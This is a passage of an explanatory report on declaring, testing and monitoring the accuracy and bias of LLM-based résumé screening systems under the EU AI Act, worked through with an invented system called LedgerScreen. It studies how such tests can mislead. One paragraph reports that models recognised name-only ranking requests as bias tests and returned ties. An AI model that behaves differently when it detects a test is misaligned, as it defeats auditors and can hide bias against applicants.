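If care workers were 20 of the 1,000 qualified applicants in the test data but are half of the qualified applicants in the new pool, reweighting gives each of the 20 a weight of 25 and each of the others a weight of about 0.51. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 78 equally weighted applicants. Reweighting also fails if the new employer defines "qualified" differently, because the old labels are wrong for its jobs.

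### A local check by the employer

An employer can find out whether the declared figures hold for its own applicants by testing the system on them, and the provider can supply the procedure. The employer randomly selects past applications for the job. Without seeing any scores, recruiters decide which applicants were qualified. The employer then runs the applications through the system with the settings it plans to use.

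The number of qualified applicants determines how precisely this measures sensitivity. The intervals below assume that the system advances 80% of them.

| Qualified applicants in the check | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | Applications to read at a base rate of 20% | Applications to read at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61% to 91% | 125 | 500 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 250 | 1,000 |
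| 100 | 71% to 87% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A reasonable minimum for the test sample is 50 qualified applicants. If 20% of applicants are qualified, a recruiter would need to review about 250 applications to find that many, which takes about 42 hours at ten minutes each. The sample would also include about 200 unqualified applicants, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about 5 points.

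The provider should also say in advance which result counts as a failure. For a declared sensitivity of 80%, it could tell employers not to rely on the system if 34 or fewer of the 50 qualified applicants advance. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail this check about 3% of the time. If sensitivity were only 60% in the employer's pool, the system would fail about 90% of the time. At 70% it would fail only 43% of the time, so a pass doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

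### Employers too small to test

Many employers can't do this. If a firm gets 40 applications, eight of them from qualified people, and the system advances six of the eight, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 41% to 93%.

That firm has little need for the system, though, since a recruiter can read 40 applications in less than seven hours. The objection is stronger for a five-person company that advertises a remote job and gets 1,000 applications. It has enough applicants for a check, but nobody there can spare a week to do it.

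The vendor can combine results from similar customers. If twenty firms hire for similar jobs and agree on what "qualified" means, eight qualified applicants from each would give a combined sample of 160. A firm with unusual requirements would still get a figure that mainly describes the other firms.

The vendor could also offer a test that needs no past applicants. Castleman and colleagues designed their method to work with an organisation's own job postings, so a product could generate résumé pairs from the employer's advert and report how often the system picks the better one. This mainly requires calls to the model rather than recruiters' time. But a good result is only mildly reassuring, because most models did worse on real résumés.

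An employer that built its own system on a general-purpose model has no vendor to turn to. If it can't test the system, it can use the scores to decide which applications to read first, as long as someone reads the rest too.

The AI Act requires the provider to state the level of accuracy that can be expected, so a vendor should not advertise one sensitivity figure and rely on customers' local checks to find out whether it holds. If most of its customers are too small to run those checks, the vendor has to test more kinds of applicant pool itself or declare accuracy for a narrower range of pools.

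## Why a fixed benchmark score is not enough

A published benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A screening system's score can be far higher than its accuracy in use, and this year's score may not apply to the version the vendor runs next year. Benchmarks do take much less time and money than testing on many kinds of applicant pool, and they make systems easy to compare because every provider runs the same items.

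### How a score can mislead

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which can include a benchmark's items and their correct answers. This is called contamination. If a model saw 30% of the test applications in training and judges all of those correctly, but gets only 80% of the others right, it scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86%, while an employer can expect 80% accuracy on new applicants. Model makers rarely publish their training data, so a vendor usually can't check it for contamination. The vendor can instead write new items of the same kind and see whether the score drops.

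A vendor can also fit its system to the test by accident. Suppose the vendor tries 20 prompts on the same 200 qualified applicants and keeps the prompt with the highest sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 80% for all 20 and their errors are independent, the best result will typically be about 85%. The extra 5 points are due to luck and won't carry over to other applicants. The vendor should choose its prompt and threshold on one set of applications and measure the declared figures on another.

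Some tests are too easy to tell good models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this problem in 60 general benchmarks. If s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, their index is

saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the uncertainty. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count is rough because the standard error formula uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so it treats a test with 400 items as if it had 20. When the full number was used, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order changed little. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the items private made no clear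 difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Models can also score near the maximum on a résumé test because it is easy. Five of the nine models that Castleman and colleagues tested came close to a perfect score on résumé pairs with three differences in qualifications, but all five did worse on pairs with one. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a near-perfect score can mean that models have mastered a task. In screening, that conclusion is fair only if the test applicants are as hard to tell apart as real ones.

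Many tests use invented résumés because real ones, such as those collected for *AutoScreen-FW*, seldom come with a reliable judgement of the applicant. An invented résumé usually states each qualification clearly, while a real one may only imply it. Vague qualities are also harder for models to compare. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, models chose the better candidate in 85% of pairs that differed in educational credentials, but 81% of pairs that differed in soft skills such as curiosity.

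### General ability scores

A vendor might quote the model maker's results for reasoning, knowledge or bias instead of running its own tests. A benchmark has high construct validity if it measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased one that reasons poorly.

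Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, matched rankings from reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings from other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a vendor that quotes it may mostly be reporting how well the model reasons.

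Desai and colleagues also found that rankings depended more on a benchmark's design than on the group it covered. Results for gender and race from the same benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender from different benchmarks. A low gender bias score on one task is therefore weak evidence of low gender bias on another, such as scoring résumés.

### Right once or right every time

A provider that runs each test item only once can miss inconsistency, even if the test is good. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they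 averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

These figures don't transfer directly to screening. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for scanned résumés but less for ordinary text. The researchers also built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which excluded the many easy tasks that models never fail.

The distinction between average and consistent accuracy also applies to screening job applicants. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it advances 80% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies for four similar jobs. If the system's errors are independent, the person has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of advancing in all four. If the system always rejects the same 20% of qualified people, the chance is 80%. A provider can distinguish the two cases by running each test application several times, in a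 few equivalent versions, and reporting the share of qualified applicants who advance every time.

### What the hiring benchmarks cover

Benchmarks made for hiring avoid the worst mismatch between test and task, but each covers only part of the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, which dates from 2024. *FAIRE* (2025) followed, and Vohra and Ravikiran used a newer benchmark, AgentFairBench, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026).

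| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| JobFair | Gender bias, using real anonymised résumés | Other kinds of bias, and whether the model recognises qualified applicants |
| *FAIRE* | Racial and gender bias in 10 job categories, with 10 job descriptions each | Bias by age, education or disability |
| AgentFairBench | Bias in hiring, lending and medical triage | Real résumés; the public release has only 12 hiring profiles |
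| Test by Castleman and colleagues | Whether the model picks the better of two résumés and abstains when they are equal | Applicants with different strengths, and decisions at a threshold |

None of these would measure the sensitivity of a vendor's own product at the threshold it uses. The results also go out of date. *FAIRE* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were biased against Asian and Black résumés, while audits of newer models have mostly found small gaps or gaps in the other direction. With only 12 profiles, a model's unusual output for one of them affects a twelfth of the test.

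### Fresh tests from current job adverts

Castleman and colleagues designed their method for repeated use, so a vendor can generate new résumé pairs from its customers' current job adverts for every retest. Nobody has published these résumés, so the model can't have memorised them, although its maker could still have trained it on similar ones.

Testing for bias also requires current adverts. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert strongly affected the results. Some models favoured non-white candidates when the advert used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it used language about cultural fit. If a vendor's customers have changed how they write adverts, the vendor can't rely on a bias test that used the old ones.

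Scores on a new test aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one. If pairwise correctness falls from 92% to 88%, the system may have become worse or the new pairs may be harder. The vendor can find out which by running the old version on the new pairs.

Generated pairs can't replace real applications, so the vendor also needs a set of real applications that it holds back until the final measurement. If it changes the prompt in response to a result on this set, it has started tuning the system to those applications and should retire them. With 600 qualified applicants, for example, it could use 200 for each of three releases. Testing a hosted model sends the applications to the company that hosts it, so the contract should forbid that company from training on them.

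### Checking that the test can find a fault

Some checks don't require anyone to judge the applicants. If a nursing job requires a licence and the vendor removes it from a suitable nurse's résumé, the system should change its decision from advance to reject. The vendor can report how often it does. If the system rejects 170 of 200 such résumés, it still advances 15% of otherwise suitable applicants without the licence. Removing a qualification that is useful but not mandatory should at least not raise the score.

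The vendor should remove different qualifications in turn, because a system might react strongly to a missing degree and hardly at all to missing experience. Roy and colleagues compared the effects of individual required qualifications on the score and found significant differences in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. They found such differences in only 15 combinations with yes-or-no decisions, so a vendor should run this check on the scores as well as the decisions.

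A bias test may find nothing because it cannot detect the bias. To rule this out, the vendor can plant a bias of known size. For example, in a paired test with 10,000 pairs, it could change 200 of the women's results from "advance" to "reject" and repeat the analysis. The measured gap should move by 2 percentage points. If the analysis doesn't flag a change that matters to the vendor, the test is too small or the method is wrong.

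In their study of five models, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known disparities in rankings of medical triage cases. When they planted a disparity of 0.50, they measured 0.48. When they planted one of 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.22) included zero. The test was reliable for planted disparities of 0.25 or more, while the published effects they wanted to check were much smaller. For hiring, they added enough rankings to rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places. Planting a bias can show that the analysis works, but not that the model detected the names.

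The study also suggests that a bias test can fail because the models may recognise it. When they ranked four applications that differed only in the name, they declared a tie every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. Asked afterwards what the name-only request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, they volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. A vendor testing a product that ranks applicants should therefore mix its test résumés with ordinary ones.

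The test also has to give every group the same mix of résumés. In one part of the study, rewording the prompt seemed to shift the racial gap in ratings by 0.32 points. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications. When the applications matched, the shift was 0.01 points.

### Figures belong to a version

The company that hosts a model can replace or withdraw the version behind a product name. If the vendor's software requests the model by a general name, applicants' scores can change suddenly without any change to the vendor's code. A bias can even reverse, as the gender bias did after GPT-3.5-turbo in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

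A declaration should therefore name the exact model version, and the software should request that version wherever the host offers the choice. A vendor can keep running the same open-weight model for years, but the figures for a hosted model no longer apply once the host withdraws that version. The vendor has to compare the old and new versions on the same job applications before the withdrawal, after which it can't run the old one.

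The vendor should ask for its written agreement with the model's supplier to include a notice period long enough to finish a retest, because Article 25(4), as the European Union amended it, doesn't mention notice periods.

Other changes void only some of the figures:

| Change | Which figures still hold | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | None | Set the threshold again and repeat all tests |
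| Prompt outside the tested limits | Unknown | Rerun a fixed set of applications; repeat all tests if many decisions change |
| Threshold outside the declared range | Only those that don't depend on the threshold | Recalculate the rest from the stored test scores |
| New job family or language | Those for the jobs and languages already tested | Test the new one and report it separately |
| New text-extraction software | Unknown | Rerun the original PDF and Word files |

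A new threshold is the cheapest change to deal with, because the applications keep their scores and the provider only has to count again.

### What the AI Act requires after release

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle but doesn't say how large a decline is acceptable. Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to prevent biased outputs from distorting later ones as far as possible. A language model with a fixed prompt doesn't learn from applicants. But if the vendor regularly adds recent hires to the prompt as examples of good candidates, and the system helped select those hires, its past mistakes can influence later decisions in much the same way.

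Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. Providers must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The European Commission was originally due to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the accuracy rules apply to screening systems.

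Monitoring and accuracy duties may start on different days for some systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the monitoring duty for AI in certain regulated products, two years before the accuracy rules apply to them.

### A monitoring rule for rejected applicants

Article 72 sets no sample size or threshold for action, so the provider has to choose both. Even without confirmed outcomes, the provider can detect changes in the system itself by having the software score the same 200 stored applications every week and compare the decisions with the original ones. Suppose about 5% normally differ because of randomness. If the provider investigates whenever 20 or more differ, it will have a false alarm in about 0.3% of weeks. A model update that changed 15% of the decisions would trigger an alarm 98% of the time.

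This check misses changes in the applicants, because the stored applications stay the same. To detect those changes, someone has to check whether the system is rejecting qualified people. In the running example, the system rejects 760 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those 760 (5.3%) are qualified. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications a month. Each month, the software randomly selects 50 rejected and 50 advanced applications and mixes them. Recruiters judge them without seeing the scores or decisions, using the same instructions as in the original test. Their review takes about 17 hours a month.

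After six months, the recruiters will have read 300 rejected applications. Under the rule, they raise an alarm as soon as they find 25 qualified applicants among them. The table's figures apply if the base rate is still 20% and specificity is still 90%.

| True sensitivity | Qualified applicants expected among 300 rejected | Chance of an alarm within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as declared) | 16 | 2% |
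| 70% | 23 | 37% |
| 60% | 30 | 86% |

The provider can check the count every month without increasing the risk of a false alarm, because the count never goes down. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the alarm will typically come after about five months. The rule will usually miss a decline to 70%, and detecting one requires paying for more reviews or combining the results of similar customers.

An alarm doesn't prove that sensitivity has fallen. If the base rate rose to 30% and sensitivity stayed at 80%, the recruiters would find about 26 qualified applicants among the 300. The sample of advanced applications helps to separate the two explanations. With A applicants advanced and R rejected, and with p and m as the qualified shares found in the two samples,

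sensitivity = A·p / (A·p + R·m)

Suppose the system advanced 1,320 of 6,000 applicants over the six months and rejected 4,680. The recruiters reviewed 300 applicants from each group and judged 195 of the advanced ones (65%) and 30 of the rejected ones (10%) qualified. Applied to all 6,000 applicants, these rates imply that the system advanced 858 qualified applicants and rejected 468. Its estimated sensitivity is 858/(858 + 468), or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 72%, so the declared 80% no longer holds for this employer.

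These samples are too small to monitor sensitivity by group. The provider can still track each group's selection rate, which it can calculate without confirmed outcomes, and investigate if the impact ratio moves away from its declared value.

If the estimate confirms an alarm, the provider should tell the employer to stop relying on the figure and should check whether other customers using the same version have the same problem. The employer can also recheck the applications for jobs that are still open. In this example, about 470 of the 4,680 people the system rejected were qualified.

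## A complete declaration, worked through

Suppose a vendor's whole declaration is "95% accurate and tested for bias". If 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, a system that rejects everyone is 95% accurate, even though it turns away all 50 qualified people. A system that advances 40 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants is also 95% accurate (40 + 910 = 950 correct decisions), but it turns away only ten qualified people. Another vendor might use "95% accurate" to mean that its system picked the better of two résumés in 95% of pairs, or that it agreed 95% of the time with recruiters who had already seen its scores.

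The number of test cases matters too. If the system got 19 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 76% to 99%. If it got 1,900 of 2,000 right, the interval runs from 94% to 96%. Also, a system can be accurately described as "tested for bias" even if the test found severe bias.

The employer also can't tell which jobs, prompt or model version the 95% comes from, so it won't notice when the figure stops applying.

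### What vendors publish today

Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore* (2025), a datasheet for the HiredScore recruitment software, has a green tick beside "Testing HiredScore's system of reading is not generating Bias". That line doesn't specify a test, group or result.

PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* explains more about how its product works. A language model matches the skills in a résumé to those in the job description, and ordinary code then calculates the score. PageUp calls the calculation consistent and repeatable, and acknowledges that language models can produce variable results. But if the model finds nine matching skills in one run and eight in the next, the code may give the same résumé two different scores, so an employer needs a flip rate measured across both steps together.

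The most detailed published figures are in the bias audits that New York City requires. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024) covers a résumé ranker from Gem, a recruitment software company. The ranker scores résumés against criteria that recruiters write and weight. Of 7,903 men, 50.2% scored above the median, compared with 46.5% of 3,946 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.93. The summary also reports the number of applicants whose gender was unknown (4,097, about a quarter of the total), the settings tested (the default weights) and the groups left out, such as older and disabled applicants.

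BABL AI gave the audit a "PASS". The summary gives no accuracy figure, and the city's law doesn't require one. The summary identifies the model only as a large language model and prints no confidence intervals, although BABL AI's criteria call for an uncertainty analysis. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, based on 420 of them and 322 people in the reference group. The printed counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 1.01, so the true ratio could be below four-fifths, or there could be no disparity.

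Eightfold, the hiring software vendor, has far more data. Its *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) compares 10.4 million assessments of women with 13.4 million of men and finds an impact ratio of 0.96. With samples this large, chance hardly affects the ratio. But Eightfold excluded another 75 million records because it didn't know the candidate's gender. If people who state their gender differ from those who don't, the ratio for all candidates could be quite different, and no confidence interval would show it. Eightfold announces "We passed" but concedes that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. The page gives no accuracy figure.

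For Eightfold's separate AI interviewer, too few real candidates had stated their race, so the company had a language model play the candidates. The test used 12 personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and signalled race only through names. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) warns that real interviews may differ from the simulated ones, but still passes the product. Such a test can't show whether the interviewer marks down a real group for the way its members speak or the jobs they have held.

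Many other audits disclose less. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. For 62% of the audits, they couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for. Some audits used random numbers as applicants' scores. Others appeared under different employers' names with many identical results, probably because the auditor had pooled the employers' data. An employer could therefore publish an audit with little or none of its own data.

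Missing demographic data also made the impact ratios hard to interpret. Where audits disclosed how many applicants were of unknown sex or race, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratios could move. They found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% could if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants.

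Vendors can report uncertainty. In their 2025 comparison of Eightfold's Match Score with general-purpose models, Anzenberg and colleagues gave 95% intervals for both accuracy and bias. GPT-4o's lowest impact ratio for race was 0.774, plus or minus 0.071. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but the interval extends to about 0.85, so the failure is less certain than it would seem from the ratio alone.

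### The full declaration

LedgerScreen 2.3 is an invented screening system for payroll and accounting jobs. In its test, as in the running example, 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the system advances 160 of them along with 80 of the 800 unqualified applicants. The counts in the table below are also invented, but the percentages and intervals are calculated from them. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

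| Field | What the vendor declares | Employer's decision | False comfort if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | LedgerScreen 2.3; hosted model, version of 14 May 2027; scores from 0 to 100, threshold 70; PDF and Word files | Whether the figures describe the product on offer | Results for an older version, or for the model alone, pass for this product's |
| Permitted use | Payroll and accounting jobs in Germany, Austria and Ireland; applications in German or English; 5% to 40% of applicants qualified | Which vacancies to screen with it | Good results for accountants seem to cover nurses |
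| Permitted changes | The employer writes the job description and up to 200 words about the company, and sets the threshold between 60 and 80. The vendor locks the rest | Whether to customise the prompt | The figures seem to survive any rewording |
| Reference standard | Two payroll recruiters judged 1,000 real applications from five employers without seeing scores. They agreed on 900 (kappa 0.69), and a third settled the rest. By each recruiter's own labels, sensitivity is 77% and 82% | Whether "qualified" means the same to the employer | Agreement with past decisions passes for accuracy |
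| Sensitivity | 160 of 200, 80% (74% to 85%) | Whether the loss of good applicants is acceptable | High overall accuracy hides wrongful rejections |
| Specificity | 720 of 800, 90% (88% to 92%). Near misses: 132 of 200, 66%. Clearly unsuitable: 588 of 600, 98% | How much reading to expect | Easy test cases make the system look better |
| Other thresholds | At 60: sensitivity 90%, specificity 78%. At 80: 62% and 96% | Where to set the threshold | A new threshold looks harmless |
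| Precision | 30%, 67% and 84% when 5%, 20% and 40% of applicants are qualified | How many advanced applicants to review for each vacancy | A figure from a strong pool seems to hold in a weak one |
| Comparison | A keyword filter that advances the same number finds 110 of 200, 55% (48% to 62%) | Whether to buy the product at all | 80% sounds good with nothing beside it |
| Paired tests | Woman's name instead of a man's: 1.0 point fewer advance (0.4 to 1.6). Turkish name instead of a German one: 0.4 points fewer (−0.2 to 1.0). 10,000 pairs each, from 1,000 job adverts | Whether to hide names from the model | "No significant bias" may come from a test too small to find any |
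| Results by sex | Advanced: 140 of 500 men, 100 of 500 women. Impact ratio 0.71 (0.57 to 0.89); 0.55 to 0.95 across the five employers. Sensitivity: 96 of 120 men and 64 of 80 women, both 80% | Whether to review the job requirements first | A small paired gap seems to rule out unequal outcomes |
| Flip rates | 5% on an identical rerun; 8% after a change of layout | Whether to average several runs | Every score looks exact |
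| Worst permitted text | 146 of 200, 73% (66% to 79%), with the worst of 19 employers' company descriptions | Which sensitivity to plan with | The vendor's best prompt stands in for the employer's |
| Results by job and language | Payroll: 101 of 120, 84% (77% to 90%). Accounting: 59 of 80, 74% (63% to 82%). German: 123 of 150, 82% (75% to 87%). English: 37 of 50, 74% (60% to 84%) | Where to run a local check first | The average hides the weakest group |
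| Untested | Age, disability and religion; ethnic origin in real applications; scanned résumés; management jobs; recruiters' use of the scores | Which applications to read by hand | No reported problem looks like no problem |
| Date and expiry | 15 November 2027. Expires after 12 months or when the host withdraws the model. Retest sooner if 20 of 200 stored applications get a new decision, or if recruiters find 25 qualified people among 300 rejected | When to stop relying on the figures | An old result looks permanent |
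| Checked by | An independent laboratory chose the applications and reran every test. The vendor paid | How far to trust the other rows | "Audited" may mean that someone read the vendor's own report |

### From the table to a decision

Suppose an employer expects 500 applications for payroll jobs, 50 of them from qualified people. At the default threshold of 70, LedgerScreen should advance 40 of the 50 and 45 of the other 450. A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each application then needs 14 hours instead of 83, but never sees ten of the qualified applicants.

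If the employer lowers the threshold to 60, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 78%. The system then advances 45 qualified and 99 unqualified applicants, whose applications take 24 hours to read. The employer spends ten more hours reading and considers five more qualified people. An employer with only the "95% accurate" declaration couldn't calculate this tradeoff.

The AI Act distinguishes the accuracy a provider measured from the accuracy a deployer can expect. LedgerScreen's sensitivity was measured at 80%, but it was only 73% with the least favourable of 19 employers' company descriptions. A cautious employer should plan for 73% until it has tested the system with its own description. At that rate, the system would miss 13 or 14 of the 50 qualified applicants instead of ten.

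In the paired test, changing a man's name to a woman's made one applicant in 100 lose a place, far too few to explain why the system advances 28% of men and 20% of women. The recruiters judged 120 men and 80 women qualified, and the system found 80% of each, though with this sample the true sensitivities could differ by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Before using the system, the employer should check whether the recruiters' requirements, such as an unbroken work history, matter for the job.

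The intervals for payroll and accounting overlap, so the 10-point difference between them may be due to chance. An employer hiring accountants should still plan with 74% rather than 80%, because it has no good reason to assume the more favourable figure.

### What an interval covers

For a share p measured on n applicants, the simplest 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 160 of 200, this gives 80% ± 5.5 points. The table's range of 74% to 85% comes from a slightly different method that works better for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. A vendor should print the counts as well as the percentages so that readers can calculate an interval if the vendor leaves it out, as they can from the counts in the Gem audit.

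The interval accounts only for chance in which applicants were included in the test. It doesn't account for mistakes by the recruiters who decided who was qualified, so the table also gives sensitivity by each recruiter's own labels. It also doesn't cover a new prompt, a later model version or an employer with different applicants. Testing 20,000 qualified payroll applicants would narrow the interval to about half a percentage point on either side, but it wouldn't show how well the model screens nurses.

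A range for precision has to allow for errors in both sensitivity and specificity. If 5% of applicants are qualified, LedgerScreen's precision is 30%. It would be about 25% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the low ends of their intervals (74% and 88%), and about 36% if both were at the high ends (85% and 92%). An employer that wants ten qualified applicants to interview should therefore expect to read between 28 and 40 applications.

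### The system alone, or the system and the recruiter

Every figure in the table describes how LedgerScreen performs without a recruiter. A vendor might object that a person makes the final decision, so the declaration should describe LedgerScreen and the recruiter together. Human review is common. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it.

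If recruiters read only the applications that the system advances, however, they can't reverse its rejections. The combined sensitivity of the system and the recruiter is then the system's sensitivity multiplied by the share of qualified applicants whom the recruiter keeps. Suppose the recruiter keeps 90% of the qualified applicants and removes 80% of the unqualified ones. Of the 240 people LedgerScreen advances, 144 qualified and 16 unqualified applicants remain. Precision rises from 67% to 90%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. A vendor that declared only the combined precision would take credit for the recruiter's work and hide the rejected applicants whom no recruiter saw.

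Recruiters who read every application could correct the system's mistakes in both directions, but only if they don't automatically follow its recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified, so choosing three necessarily meant favouring one group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias exactly.

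Without recommendations, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time for well-paid jobs such as construction manager. When the simulated AI recommended white candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time when it recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates.

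Hiring experience made no significant difference. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people choose against stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

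The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters would follow a system that prefers clearly weaker candidates. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. The participants also had little time, and most were not professional recruiters. But real applicants near a threshold are often about equally good too, and recruiters are often in a hurry.

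There is also evidence that human review makes shortlists fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied gender bias in recruiting, using a fairness ratio where higher is more equal. The algorithm alone reached at most 0.699. Recruiters choosing from its recommendations reached 0.791, so their review corrected only part of its bias. Recruiters who searched without any recommendations did slightly better, at 0.813. But many recruiters who reviewed the recommendations then searched for candidates themselves, and those later choices were the fairest. Across both stages, recruiters who used the recommendations chose more fairly than those who did not.

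A combined accuracy figure could hide changes in how recruiters judge applicants. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested 290 participants to compare decision software that recommended an answer with software built around weighing hypotheses. Participants performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them accept weaker evidence and changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. In hiring, the same overall accuracy could come with more wrongful rejections.

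The declaration should therefore give figures for the system alone. A vendor that claims human review makes its product safer should test that separately, using past applications so that no real applicant is affected. Some recruiters would see the system's scores and others wouldn't, and the vendor would report sensitivity and specificity for each group. The vendor could also plant 100 wrong scores among the correct ones. If the recruiters overruled 30 of them, review would catch 30% of such errors, with an interval of 22% to 40%. The result would apply only to recruiters with similar training and workloads, so a large employer should repeat the test with its own staff.

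Changing what recruiters see may also help. CERRE recommends telling users how uncertain each result is. LedgerScreen could flag scores between 65 and 75 as borderline and send those applications to a recruiter without showing the score. The vendor would have to test this version too, because it would no longer reject everyone below 70.

### Declaring too little, or only the good parts

A cautious vendor that measures a sensitivity of 80% might declare 60% so that no customer can complain, but this would make its monitoring useless. Under the rule described earlier, finding 25 qualified people among 300 rejected applicants raises an alarm. If the vendor had declared 60%, recruiters would expect to find 30, so the alarm would have to be set above 30. The system's sensitivity could then fall from 80% to 60% without raising an alarm.

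The remedy is to require the test result, with its counts, as well as the expected level. A vendor can forecast cautiously, but an independent tester can check a result of 160 out of 200. Vendors also lose sales by forecasting low if competitors publish their forecasts in the same form.

Vendors have a stronger incentive to choose flattering measures. In the test by Anzenberg and colleagues, GPT-4o had an impact ratio of 0.997 for gender and 0.774 for race. A vendor that built on GPT-4o could truthfully advertise near-perfect gender equality and leave out race. A fixed list of fields prevents this if vendors must fill in every field and may enter "not tested".

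A fixed list doesn't stop a vendor from raising its specificity by adding clearly unsuitable applicants to the test. Before running the test, the vendor should write down the mix of applicants, the measures and the rule for excluding results. It should also let somebody else choose the applications.

### Helping applicants or vendors to game the test

Applicants could learn something from a detailed declaration, but they would learn little from the table, which contains no prompt, test résumé or text that fooled the model. They couldn't use the 73% for the worst company description to write a better résumé. Vendors could give customers and authorities the details of security tests in a confidential annex.

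Vendors may game a standard test by tuning their prompts to job applications they already know. An independent laboratory should keep its test applications secret, replace them regularly and limit how often a vendor can retest. It should report only totals, because with enough attempts a vendor could learn even from pass or fail results for each application.

### What the tests cost

Most of the cost is human labour. For the LedgerScreen test, two recruiters each read 1,000 applications and a third read the 100 they disagreed on. At ten minutes per application, that takes 350 hours. If recruiters cost €40 an hour, the labels cost €14,000.

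Running the model is cheap by comparison. The two paired tests require 40,000 scores, and the tests of company descriptions, layouts and repeat runs require another 22,000. Anzenberg and colleagues paid between $0.80 and $21 per 1,000 scores in 2025, depending on the model. At those prices, all 62,000 would cost about $50 to $1,300. The laboratory's rerun would double that, and the laboratory would also charge for its staff.

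For a start-up, €14,000 plus a laboratory's fee is a serious expense, and testing a product for ten job families would cost far more. But a small vendor can start with one job family and mark the rest as untested. It can also reuse the labels for the next model version, as long as nobody has tuned the system to them. Several vendors could share the cost of one set of labelled applications. CERRE suggests standard test data sets and procedures for particular uses of AI, which would help small vendors most.

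A vendor that still can't afford to measure how many qualified people its product rejects could sell it as a tool for sorting applications that recruiters then read in full. Otherwise, applicants bear the consequences of the missing test.

### Who checks, and in what form

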